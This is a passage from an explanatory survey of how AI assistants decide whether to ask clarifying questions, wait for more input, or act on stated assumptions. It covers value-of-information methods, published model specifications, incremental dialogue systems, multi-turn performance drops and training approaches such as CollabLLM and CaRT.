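Waiting always costs 0.5, but it saves the 2 that a question costs whenever the user adds something first. It is therefore better than asking immediately if the chance of that is above 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. Waiting and then asking if necessary costs 0.9 on average, so acting immediately is only as good if the assistant is at least 1 − 0.9/30, or 97%, confident. Waiting is better than acting even in the repairable case, where acting was worth 8.5.

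The assistant can use this calculation to decide when to stop waiting, a rule the waiting view lacks. The chance that the user is still typing falls as the silence continues. The assistant should stop waiting once that chance, multiplied by the cost of a question, is less than the cost of waiting longer. The cost of waiting can also change during a task, since information may become less valuable as the task goes on.

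If the answer might be wrong, a single question may not be enough. In the misheard-speech example above, the assistant was 79% sure that the user meant the supplier call, and acting on that is worth about 3.8. Asking again through the same recogniser is worth 5.0 after subtracting 2 for the question, because a second "supplier call" would raise the probability to 97%, while a contradictory reply would show that something was wrong.

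### Letting a language model estimate the numbers

The Thursday example has two possible meanings and a convenient set of values. Open-ended requests come with neither, so recent methods get a language model to supply the estimates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published one such method in January. At each turn it works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible intent, such as each disease a patient might have.
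2. It works from a small set of questions with a fixed range of answers, such as yes or no. In the guessing tasks, the model writes five at a time.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible intent would answer. Combined with the probabilities from the first step, this gives the chance of each answer.
4. The model then re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received each answer, and the program finds the value of the best action in each case. The average of these values, minus the value of acting now, is the question's value of information.
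5. The program subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question still has a positive value, the assistant asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, a game of 20 Questions with 100 possible animals, a correct guess earned 1 point. In the second, which used real doctor–patient chats, choosing the right diagnosis from 15 diseases earned 10 points. In the third, the assistant predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of their earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped on a simulated website using a request from which the researchers had removed details. They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a chosen threshold.

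Two conversations show how the method differs from a confidence threshold. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, alpaca, while a rule requiring 90% confidence would have continued to the seventeenth. In the medical case, the same rule would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The method continued to the thirteenth, by which time the diagnosis had changed to constipation. More questions were worth asking in the medical case because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal.

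The overall results are good, though less uniform than Dong and colleagues suggest. For GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the two guessing tasks combined, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the method scored 9.07, against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. The method led by a few hundredths of a point on flights and roughly tied with the best-tuned threshold on shopping.

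Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of question costs with Gemini. The table shows the combined guessing score for their method and for whichever alternative scored best at each cost, selected after the results were in.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 (90% confidence) | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 (90% confidence) | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 (five questions) | 5.01 |
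| 0.10 | 2.28 (50% confidence) | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

The largest gain that Dong and colleagues claim is the lead of 1.36 at a cost of 0.05. For the same model, task and cost, their appendix lists 4.05 for their method and 3.79 for the best alternative, a lead of only 0.26. They don't explain the discrepancy. Their method lost at the two highest costs.

The tests also leave out the risk that makes the Thursday request difficult. A wrong diagnosis earned nothing, the same as no diagnosis, so "high stakes" only meant a larger reward for a correct one. An assistant that can lose 20 points by acting has a reason to hold back that was absent from these tasks.

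### When the user can correct the answer

Dong and colleagues' method treats every action as final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a bad answer. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose five things the user might have meant and score how well each one fits the conversation, then turns those scores into probabilities. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each meaning. The average of these answer scores, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now. If the user can respond, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt and subtracts the user's effort in writing the correction. It sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning, so if that probability is 70%, the chance of a correction is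 30%.

REVOIR then drafts five questions, simulates a reply to each one under each of the five meanings, and scores the answers that would follow. It asks the best question only if:

expected value after the reply − effort of reading the question − effort of replying > value of acting now

The first test used ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. With no chance of correction, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.537 when it used REVOIR, which asked about two questions per conversation. Users had a budget of 100 words to read and 50 to write. A model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, so REVOIR closed about a third of the gap between answering immediately and knowing the answer. A version that maximised information gain asked as many questions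 as REVOIR but scored 0.526. With larger budgets, it asked up to nine questions and still did not outscore REVOIR.

When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget, as expected from the repairable Thursday case. At the smallest budget, the average number of questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but the user made 1.25 corrections, so total clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, rose slightly to 2.24. At the largest budget, the total fell from 5.57 to 3.85. The other methods mostly asked more questions when the user could correct them. Longer reasoning did not substitute for the calculation either. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very little at reasoning settings above "low".

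The benefit of corrections depends on how real users would behave. Nine people judged 89 conversations, and their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72. But they would have rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulated user did, either because the answer satisfies them or because they don't notice the problem.

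When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had some time to reason, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, because it covered several interpretations instead of choosing one. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise the extra length, and for a factual question a short list may well suit the user better than being asked which version they meant. But an assistant can't cover several interpretations this way when it has to act, such as when a user asks it to cancel a meeting and it could be either of two.

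In the second test, an assistant prepared breakfast in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Asking at every opportunity satisfied about 51% of the preferences of users outside the training group and took 22 questions. REVOIR satisfied about 50% with two questions. When given other users' profiles as examples, it satisfied 56%. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 43% and needed more than nine questions.

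Those gains depended on giving the decision rule a good set of possibilities to work on. In the successful version, the model kept a separate probability for each preference. A version that used the same rule but assigned probabilities to whole sets of preferences satisfied only 33 to 36% without examples, about the same as an ordinary agent that asked as many questions.

### Probabilities that come from the model itself

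The obvious objection is that the model that might misunderstand the user also estimates how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the assistant puts the probability of the budget review at 95% when the true figure is 70%. It acts because 95% is above the 93% threshold, and it calculates an expected result of 8.5. The true expected result is 1, while asking would have been worth 8. The opposite error does much less damage. If the assistant estimates 70% and the true figure is 95%, it asks an unnecessary question and gets 8 instead of 8.5.

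Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical problem. If the probabilities were accurate, their method should do at least as well on average as acting immediately, since it can always decline to ask. With Gemini at a cost of 0.20 it did worse, so the probabilities must have overstated the benefit of asking. They also compared the probability of the model's top guess with how often that guess was right. The two matched reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnosis, where the stakes were higher.

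Supporters of the approach can reply that the alternatives depend on the same estimates. An instruction to ask "when needed" also relies on the model's judgement of its own uncertainty, but nobody can inspect or adjust that judgement. With explicit probabilities, a designer who knows that the model is overconfident can scale its estimates down, and the Thursday figures support doing so when mistakes are serious. The estimates also don't have to be exact, since any figure below 93% leads to the same question. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing which way the model errs, and whether anyone can trust a model's confidence on real requests is a separate empirical question.

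*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of tasks in which an agent has incomplete records and must get the missing facts from a simulated operator before it submits a plan. Each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much each fact would improve the plan. Researchers can therefore measure a question's worth without relying on the judgment of the model that asked it.

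A solver can't help if the user hasn't decided what they want, as with the details of the toast for Taylor, because there is no fact to find. A POMDP can in principle represent a state that changes during the conversation, but Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both treat the user's intent as fixed from the start. Neither method counts the benefit of a question that helps the user make up their mind.

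### Putting a price on the user's effort

The example set the cost of the Thursday question at 2 and the value of a wrong cancellation at −20. In practice, somebody has to choose these numbers. Dong and colleagues describe their method as parameter-free because it needs no tuned confidence threshold, but it still needs these values. Their model also assigns the same cost to every question, so it doesn't account for the tenth being more tiresome than the first. They acknowledge this simplification.

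REVOIR instead penalizes messages by their length in words. There is no penalty up to the user's budget, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. A word budget is easier for a user to understand than an abstract score. As printed, though, the formula applies the budget to each message separately, so ten short questions would incur no penalty. Neither method accounts for disruption to someone's concentration, which Horvitz treated as central and later researchers have measured.

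A rough estimate of a question's cost is often enough. In the irreversible case, asking was the right choice at any cost below 9, so the designer's estimate of 2 could be too low by a factor of four without changing the decision. In the repairable case, the break-even cost is only 1.5, so a small change could alter the decision, but the stakes are also small. If the question cost 1 instead of 2, acting instead of asking would lose half a point. The estimate matters most when users differ widely. Horvitz addressed this by letting LookOut's users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

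Choosing a good cost for questions helps only if it changes what the assistant does. When Dong and colleagues raised the cost of a question from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini asked half as many questions, but GPT-4.1 only went from 11.8 to 11.5 per animal game. GPT-4.1 presumably estimated the value of its questions to be so far above both costs that the increase made little difference.

### Looking only one question ahead

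Some questions are worth asking only if another question follows. Suppose the assistant doesn't know which of the two meetings the user means, or whether to cancel it for everyone or only withdraw the user. All four combinations are equally likely. A right action is still worth 10, a wrong one −20 and doing nothing 0. After one answer, the assistant would have a 50% chance of being right, so acting would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, which is still worse than doing nothing. If the assistant looks only one question ahead, it will therefore value either question at zero and ask neither, because each question subtracts 2. Yet asking both would be worth 10 − 4 = 6.

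The animal game has the same structure. Without questions, GPT-4.1 guessed correctly about 1% of the time. A yes-or-no question can at most double the chance that the best guess is right, so the first question could add only about 0.01 to the expected score, or 0.02 if "maybe" counts as a third answer. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a model that calculated the value of the next question accurately would have asked none. GPT-4.1 asked more than eleven and guessed 74% of the animals, a gain well above the total penalty. The model seems to have overestimated the value of each question, which happened to make up for looking only one question ahead. Improving the probabilities without also looking further ahead could therefore make such a system worse.

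The REVOIR paper calls its estimate "tractable but myopic" and leaves longer planning to future work. Looking two questions ahead would solve the four-way example, but it requires far more simulation. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, the system has ten outcomes to simulate for the first question and a hundred for the first two. Letting the assistant consider combined questions takes less computation. "Should I call off the supplier call for everyone, or just take you off the invitation, or did you mean the budget review?" is longer than either question alone, but it can get both details in one reply, and a one-step calculation can capture its value.

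## Act on stated assumptions and correct mistakes

Choosing the best question takes time, and the user sees no result until the assistant stops asking. The assistant can instead act on a reasonable guess, tell the user what it assumed, and change the result if the user objects. If a user asked, "Write a toast for Taylor", it would write one and add, "I've assumed this is for a retirement party and kept it light. Let me know if you'd like something more serious."

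### The case for going first

Users can learn what they want faster from a draft than from a list of questions. Someone who has never given a toast may not know what tone they want, but they can read a jokey draft and see that Taylor would hate it. They may also notice choices that neither side would have thought to discuss, such as whether to mention the year the office flooded, and a list of questions covering all of these would be longer than the toast.

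Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to correct it, as a question would, but the user needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong. That is why acting was the better choice in the repairable version of the Thursday example, even though a repair was more trouble than a question. Much of what people ask for is also easy to discard. If a draft, an explanation or a piece of code that nobody has run is wrong, the user has lost little more than the time it took to read it.

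Subramonyam and colleagues' worry about first drafts applies here, since the user may settle for the jokey toast without noticing that there was a choice. Supporters of acting first can reply that a user who reads the note "kept it light" will realize that a serious toast was possible. That seems plausible, but none of the studies described so far tested whether such a note stops people from settling for the first version.

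### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI wants its models to behave much like this when the result is only text. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should look for missing details in the context, in files or on the web before it asks the user. Unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what further information would help. Where possible, it should ask and begin preliminary work at the same time.

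Three of the examples in this version, dated 27 October 2025, show when OpenAI wants the model to act on an assumption and when to ask first. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking which Rochester they mean before answering counts as a violation. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model should ask which of three teams they mean, unless its memory shows that they follow one of them. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about the tone and any special memories before writing anything.

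The request for a card is very similar to the one for Taylor's toast, but it shows that a draft doesn't always help. OpenAI comments that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation". A draft is useful when it gives the user something to react to, and a model that knows nothing about the husband can offer very little.

For agents, the 2025 version leans towards checking. If the user's goals are unclear, the agent should "err on the side of caution" and minimise irreversible harm. It must also stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a trip to London. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks whether they are right before it books anything, whereas in the Rochester case it states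 its assumption along with its answer. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them.

OpenAI also gave these instructions different levels of authority. The advice on questions and assumptions was a "guideline", which context alone could override, while the rules on scope and side effects were at "root" level, which neither developers nor users could override. An assistant could therefore learn from a user's habits to ask fewer questions about wording, but it couldn't treat those habits as permission to exceed the agreed scope.

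OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. One exception was the rule on side effects, which OpenAI moved from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. He regretted the change, though he also reported an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

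Some of the new guidance leans towards acting. OpenAI added a section on using past conversations and memories to work out what people want, which should mean fewer questions. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use this information silently or naturally when it can. That saves the user some reading, but it fits badly with stating assumptions, because users can't correct an assumption they don't know about.

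Other parts favour checking with the user. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover several readings if possible, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It should also check when the user might later regret the request, as with an angry email. The passages Mowshowitz quotes warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may predict what the user would eventually choose, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a choice the user has made. For the toast, the assistant can suggest a sincere version but shouldn't choose it for the user. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

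Anthropic relies more on the model's character and judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats needless check-ins as a drawback, because an agent can lose a lot of time waiting for a person during a long task. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking its question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. So OpenAI and Anthropic both favour acting when a mistake is easy to undo and checking when it isn't. These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledged with both versions of its document that its models do not yet fully comply.

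### Acting before the sentence ends

Engineers of spoken dialogue systems developed a technical form of this approach well before chat assistants existed. An *incremental* system processes speech word by word and can begin to act while the person is still talking. Kennington and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that hears "Hand me the green book on the left":

1. At "Hand", the system identifies the action. The robot begins to extend its arm in no particular direction, which signals that it has understood that much.
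2. The words "me the" don't identify an object, so the arm still has no target.
3. At "green book", the system knows what kind of object the person wants. The arm moves towards any green book, and the robot might say "green book" as it does so.
4. At "on the left", the system narrows the target to one book. The robot reaches for it and says "ah, here we go".

The robot's arm movement works like a stated assumption, because a person who sees the arm heading for the wrong book can object before the robot picks anything up.

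Acting this early is sensible only if the system can undo its mistakes. Many incremental systems use a framework from Schlangen and Skantze that treats each piece of information, such as a recognised word or an interpretation of it, as a unit in a network. The system can *add* a unit, *revoke* it if later input shows that it was wrong, or *commit* to it, which rules out revoking it later. For example, a speech recogniser may add "four" and then replace it with "forty" when it hears the rest of the word. Links between units record which interpretations came from which words, so when the system revokes a word, it can find the interpretations that need to change.

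In another of Kennington and colleagues' examples, a person asks a robot to move the green box, but the speech recogniser outputs "gray" instead of "green". The robot sets off towards the grey box and prepares to announce that it is going to move that box. When the recogniser revokes "gray" and adds "green", the robot changes direction. It can also correct the announcement if it hasn't finished speaking.

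A calendar assistant could treat "Cancel my Thursday meeting" in the same way. It could select the budget review and draft a cancellation notice, then discard both when the user adds "the supplier one". But it would have to send the notice last, since it can't revoke an email.

Kennington and colleagues cite comparisons in which incremental systems performed better than conventional ones and seemed more natural to users. They found very little research on incremental versions of the component that decides what to do and when, so the evidence is better for recognising and producing speech incrementally than for deciding to act early.

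### Why language models don't take things back

Current language models cannot revoke anything in this sense. Kennington and colleagues describe them as *monotonic*, meaning that new input adds to what the model has already processed but can't withdraw any of it. Suppose an assistant writes a jokey toast and the user replies, "Actually, Taylor would hate jokes." The model can then write a sincere toast, but the jokey one is still in the conversation it works from, and the model has no record of which lines depended on the mistaken assumption.

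One workaround is to start again with each new piece of input. A *restart-incremental* system processes "the", then "the dog", then "the dog barks", and forms a fresh interpretation each time. Any model can work like this. A chat assistant comes close, since it normally processes the whole conversation again at every turn, but that conversation includes its earlier answers and the guesses it made in them. Kennington and colleagues mention promising results from newer "full-duplex" models, which can take in speech while producing it.

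### When a request arrives in pieces

An early guess might do lasting damage if a model can't cleanly withdraw it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that this happens. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing Python functions, database queries, software commands and table captions, solving arithmetic problems, and summarising about twenty documents. One problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later pieces reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

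GPT-4o-mini usually played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Laban and colleagues compared these conversations with two conditions in which the model received everything in one message, either as the original instruction or as a bulleted list of the pieces. They used the list to check whether splitting the instruction had lost any information. They tested 15 models, none released after spring 2025, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

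With the bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of the performance they had with the original instruction. When the same information arrived over several turns, their scores fell by 39% on average. Every model did worse on every task, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its original performance, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into even two pieces caused the problem.

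The models could often still do the tasks, but success depended far more on how the conversation happened to go. Laban and colleagues compared each model's best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A gap of around 30 points remained even when the randomness of replies was at its lowest setting for both the model and the simulated user.

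The timing of the first attempt at an answer seemed to matter a great deal. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. In the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered on the first turn, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared.

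The difference probably overstates the effect of timing, though. A correct answer ended the conversation, so if the researchers divided each conversation into fifths based on the turns that actually took place, any correct first answer would fall in the final fifth. The models also chose when to answer, so the early and late conversations may have differed in other ways.

The answers provide more direct evidence that models fail to drop old assumptions. In four of the tasks, final answers in these conversations were 20 to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even among programs that worked, those from multi-turn conversations were 27% longer. Laban and colleagues think the models kept building on earlier attempts instead of discarding the parts that new information had contradicted. A correction made early in a long conversation may also have little effect by the end. In summaries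 written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents the user had supplied in that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second or third turn. Models may neglect earlier instructions in the same way.

In an extra translation task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when the user supplied the document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing much of what is already there, so acting early did no harm. In the snowball problem, by contrast, learning that snowballs melt invalidates the whole calculation. An assistant can more safely start early when new input mostly adds to the finished work, as when it formats a reference list while the user pastes it in.

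Laban and colleagues' test may understate how well acting on stated assumptions works, because they didn't tell the models to state any, and the simulated user supplied the next detail instead of explaining what was wrong with the last answer. A user who read "I've assumed that none of the snowballs melt" could have objected straight away. However, the test also helped the models by letting them keep trying until they got the answer right or the user ran out of details, and they still did worse than they had with one message.

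Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go even worse than their simulated ones, because the simulated users always supplied everything the model needed and never gave up. They may be right, but real users can also say "no, start again", and the tasks didn't include creative writing such as the toast. Incomplete requests are common. In a study by Chang and colleagues that the paper cites, people who had to pass on a complete question through a chat interface included every detail only 34% of the time.

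### Helping models recover

Laban and colleagues also tested two ways of repeating the user's information. In one, each new message restated everything the user had revealed so far. In the other, the user restated everything once, at the end. The table shows the average scores on four of the tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
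| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, restating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything at the end gives the model the same information as putting all the pieces in one message. The main difference is that the model's context also includes the earlier conversation, with its own wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that history and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though both had already had several chances to answer correctly. This suggests that the earlier attempts cause much of the drop in scores.

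It also explains why Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation, which is restart-incremental processing done by hand. A product could do this automatically by keeping the user's statements and removing drafts that no longer apply. But if the user then wrote "keep the second paragraph", the assistant would no longer have that paragraph.

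Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that the gap found in the original study persists even in frontier models, and their results suggest that training can reduce it. They use two copies of the same model. The teacher sees all the information in a single message, while the student sees it spread over several turns and learns to match the teacher's behaviour. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance when information was spread over several turns, and they largely kept their ability to handle single messages.

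This is encouraging for the view that assistants can act first and correct mistakes later, but the final score doesn't distinguish between a model that learned to repair bad drafts and one that learned to produce fewer of them. Only the first would support acting early. The models were also small by current standards, so the largest ones may not improve as much.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree with Laban and colleagues about the cause. They blame a gap between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean, and report that a method aimed at this gap significantly reduces the losses across a range of models. The two explanations are partly compatible, since Laban and colleagues also found that the models could do most of the tasks when given all the information at once. But if the mismatch is the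 main cause, interpreting the user better could help even without a way to revoke earlier answers.

### Mistakes the user can see and undo

An assistant should act first only if the user would be able to see a mistake and someone could reverse it. The Rochester question easily meets both conditions because the user knows which city they meant, the answer names the city, and a wrong list of colleges does no harm.

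Assumptions are harder to make visible in longer work, such as the research reports that Wen and colleagues studied. Stating an assumption helps only if the user reads it and knows enough to judge it. A user who has never heard of straight-line depreciation can't judge the statement "I've assumed straight-line depreciation." Users may also miss an important assumption in a list of twelve.

Sometimes nobody may read a stated assumption. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a model to translate Python code into JavaScript and output nothing else, and the model records its assumption about where the code will run in a comment. If another program takes the code directly, nobody may see the comment until something breaks. Silence from the user is also weak evidence, as the human check in the REVOIR study suggested.

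A mistake may be impossible to undo even if the user can see it. When an assistant says "I've cancelled the budget review, assuming that's the one you meant," the notices have already gone out. It also matters who has to undo the mistake. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can easily reverse itself to ones that would need further work from the user. By that standard, a model that keeps building on a rejected assumption fails even when it has only produced text, because the user has to start a new conversation to get rid of the assumption.

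The assistant can often change the action so that it meets both conditions. It can archive emails instead of deleting them, edit a copy of a document, or show the cancellation notice with an undo button for a minute before sending it. The delay helps only if the user is looking at the screen. If they have put their phone away, the assistant needs their permission first, just as it would to cancel the meeting immediately.

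## Learn the timing from how conversations turn out

The three approaches described so far all require a designer to write a rule about how settled an intent must be, how disruptive a question is or which mistakes are easy to undo. The right rule varies between users and tasks. For example, someone who types in short bursts needs a longer pause than someone who sends one complete message. A fourth approach is to train a model on conversations so that it learns from their outcomes when to act, ask or wait.

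Simple rules can do very badly. Many commercial chatbots handle split messages by waiting a fixed time before replying, but *Predict-then-Decide* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that three seconds may seem short to one user and far too long to another. The paper also tests two rules based on message length. One replies only if the latest message is longer than the earlier ones, and the other waits only if it is shorter. On two sets of real customer-service chats, the rules made the right choice 39 to 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. The second rule did better on both sets, but on conversations about films it was right only 42% of the time, against 61% for the first. These rules are crude and a better one may exist, but the reversal suggests that a rule fitted to one group of users can fail with another.

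### Imagining both continuations

The earliest of these systems addressed only the choice between replying and letting the user send another message. In February 2020, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *"Wait, I'm Still Talking!" Predicting the Dialogue Interaction Behavior Using Imagine-Then-Arbitrate Model*, proposed that the system should imagine both possibilities before choosing. Applied to "Cancel my Thursday meeting", their method would work like this:

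1. A model trained on users' messages writes what the user might send next, such as "the supplier one".
2. A model trained on agents' replies writes what the agent might say next, such as "Done, anything else?"
3. A classifier reads the conversation with both imagined messages and picks the more plausible continuation. If it picks the user's message, the system waits. Otherwise it replies.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the record of each conversation shows who wrote next. The imagined messages help because each model is trained on only one side of the conversation. In one example, a user asked for the address of a Pizza Hut. The agent model began its reply with "the address is", while the user model generated "i am looking for a guesthouse", which made little sense at that point. The classifier decided that the agent should reply.

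Imagining the continuations raised the classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. The best version was right 82.7% of the time on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as finding a restaurant, and 79.4% of the time on a collection of everyday chat. But the original conversations had one message per turn, and the researchers randomly split some messages at punctuation marks. The system therefore learned to tell whether a fragment was the last piece of a message, which may differ from predicting whether a real person is about to type more.

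*Predict-then-Decide*, from later the same year, used the same design on the customer-service chats, where people had split their own messages. On chats about repairs, the method was about 71% accurate, compared with 64 to 66% for the classifiers alone. Always choosing the more common action would have been about 64% accurate, so most of the improvement over that baseline came from the imagined messages. On chats with an online retailer, the method was 72% accurate, compared with 71% for always choosing the more common action.

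These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks that wrote the imagined messages were far weaker than current language models. Stronger networks would not fix the training signal, which recorded what human agents did whether or not it helped. If an agent interrupted a customer too early, the system learned to do the same.

### Why training on single replies favours answering

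Chat models are usually trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare possible replies to the same message and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This training rewards each reply for how good it looks at the time, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it leads to.

For the Thursday request, using the earlier values, cancelling the budget review immediately is worth 1 on average. If the scoring stops after one reply, asking which meeting the user means is worth −2, because the user has had to read a question and still has both meetings. If the scoring includes the user's answer and the cancellation that follows, asking is worth 8. A model would therefore learn to cancel immediately if trained on the first kind of score, and to ask if trained on the second.

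In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a coding task. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also lowercased the text and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the scoring included the turns that would follow.

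### Scoring a reply by what follows it

CollabLLM builds this longer view into its reward. For each reply that the model might give, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation with the model for up to two more turns.
2. The program scores the resulting conversation, using the formula below.
3. It repeats the simulation to get three conversations in all, and their average score is the reward for the original reply.

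score = task success − length penalty + engagement

The measure of task success depends on the task. For a maths problem, it is whether the final answer is correct. The length penalty rises with the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to prefer replies that led to better conversations. They compared the trained versions with the original model, which they tested both with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the results with simulated users for one of the trained versions.

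| Assistant | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (% passing tests) | Maths (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues correctly describe this as an average improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two alternatives, but the scores were low to begin with, and the gains are only 1.8 to 4 points. The trained model also wrote less than the original, by about 18% on code and 30% on maths, so longer output doesn't explain the gains. Looking further ahead generally improved the results, and two turns gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

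They then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People rated 56.9% of its documents at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. People took longest with the assistant that was told to ask questions instead of being trained, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

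One participant praised CollabLLM for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of", which is the benefit that supporters of waiting hope for. This is better evidence than STORM's because it comes from a person. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns, even if they would have been happy with the first draft, so the study can't show whether people would choose this much conversation.

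### Learning to recognise when there is enough information

CollabLLM learns what to ask and when to stop asking as a single skill. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model only on when to stop. Its project page gives the example of a patient with chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling arms. If the assistant stops there, it wrongly diagnoses a heart attack. If it asks about stress, the patient describes episodes of terror and a racing heart, and the assistant correctly diagnoses a panic attack. If it keeps asking, it learns that the patient's father had a heart attack at 50 and returns to the wrong diagnosis.

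Language models don't reliably ignore misleading details like this one, so in practice an unnecessary question can cost more than the user's time.

Liu and colleagues built their training data from simulated consultations:

1. After each question and answer, Llama 3.1 8B attempts the diagnosis 50 times. The share of correct attempts is the success rate at that point.
2. The researchers look for a single exchange that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They label the conversation up to and including that exchange "stop".
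3. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a less useful one, such as whether respiratory disease runs in the family, until the success rate falls below 30%. The researchers label this version "continue".
4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each label, and a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, learns from the explanations and labels.

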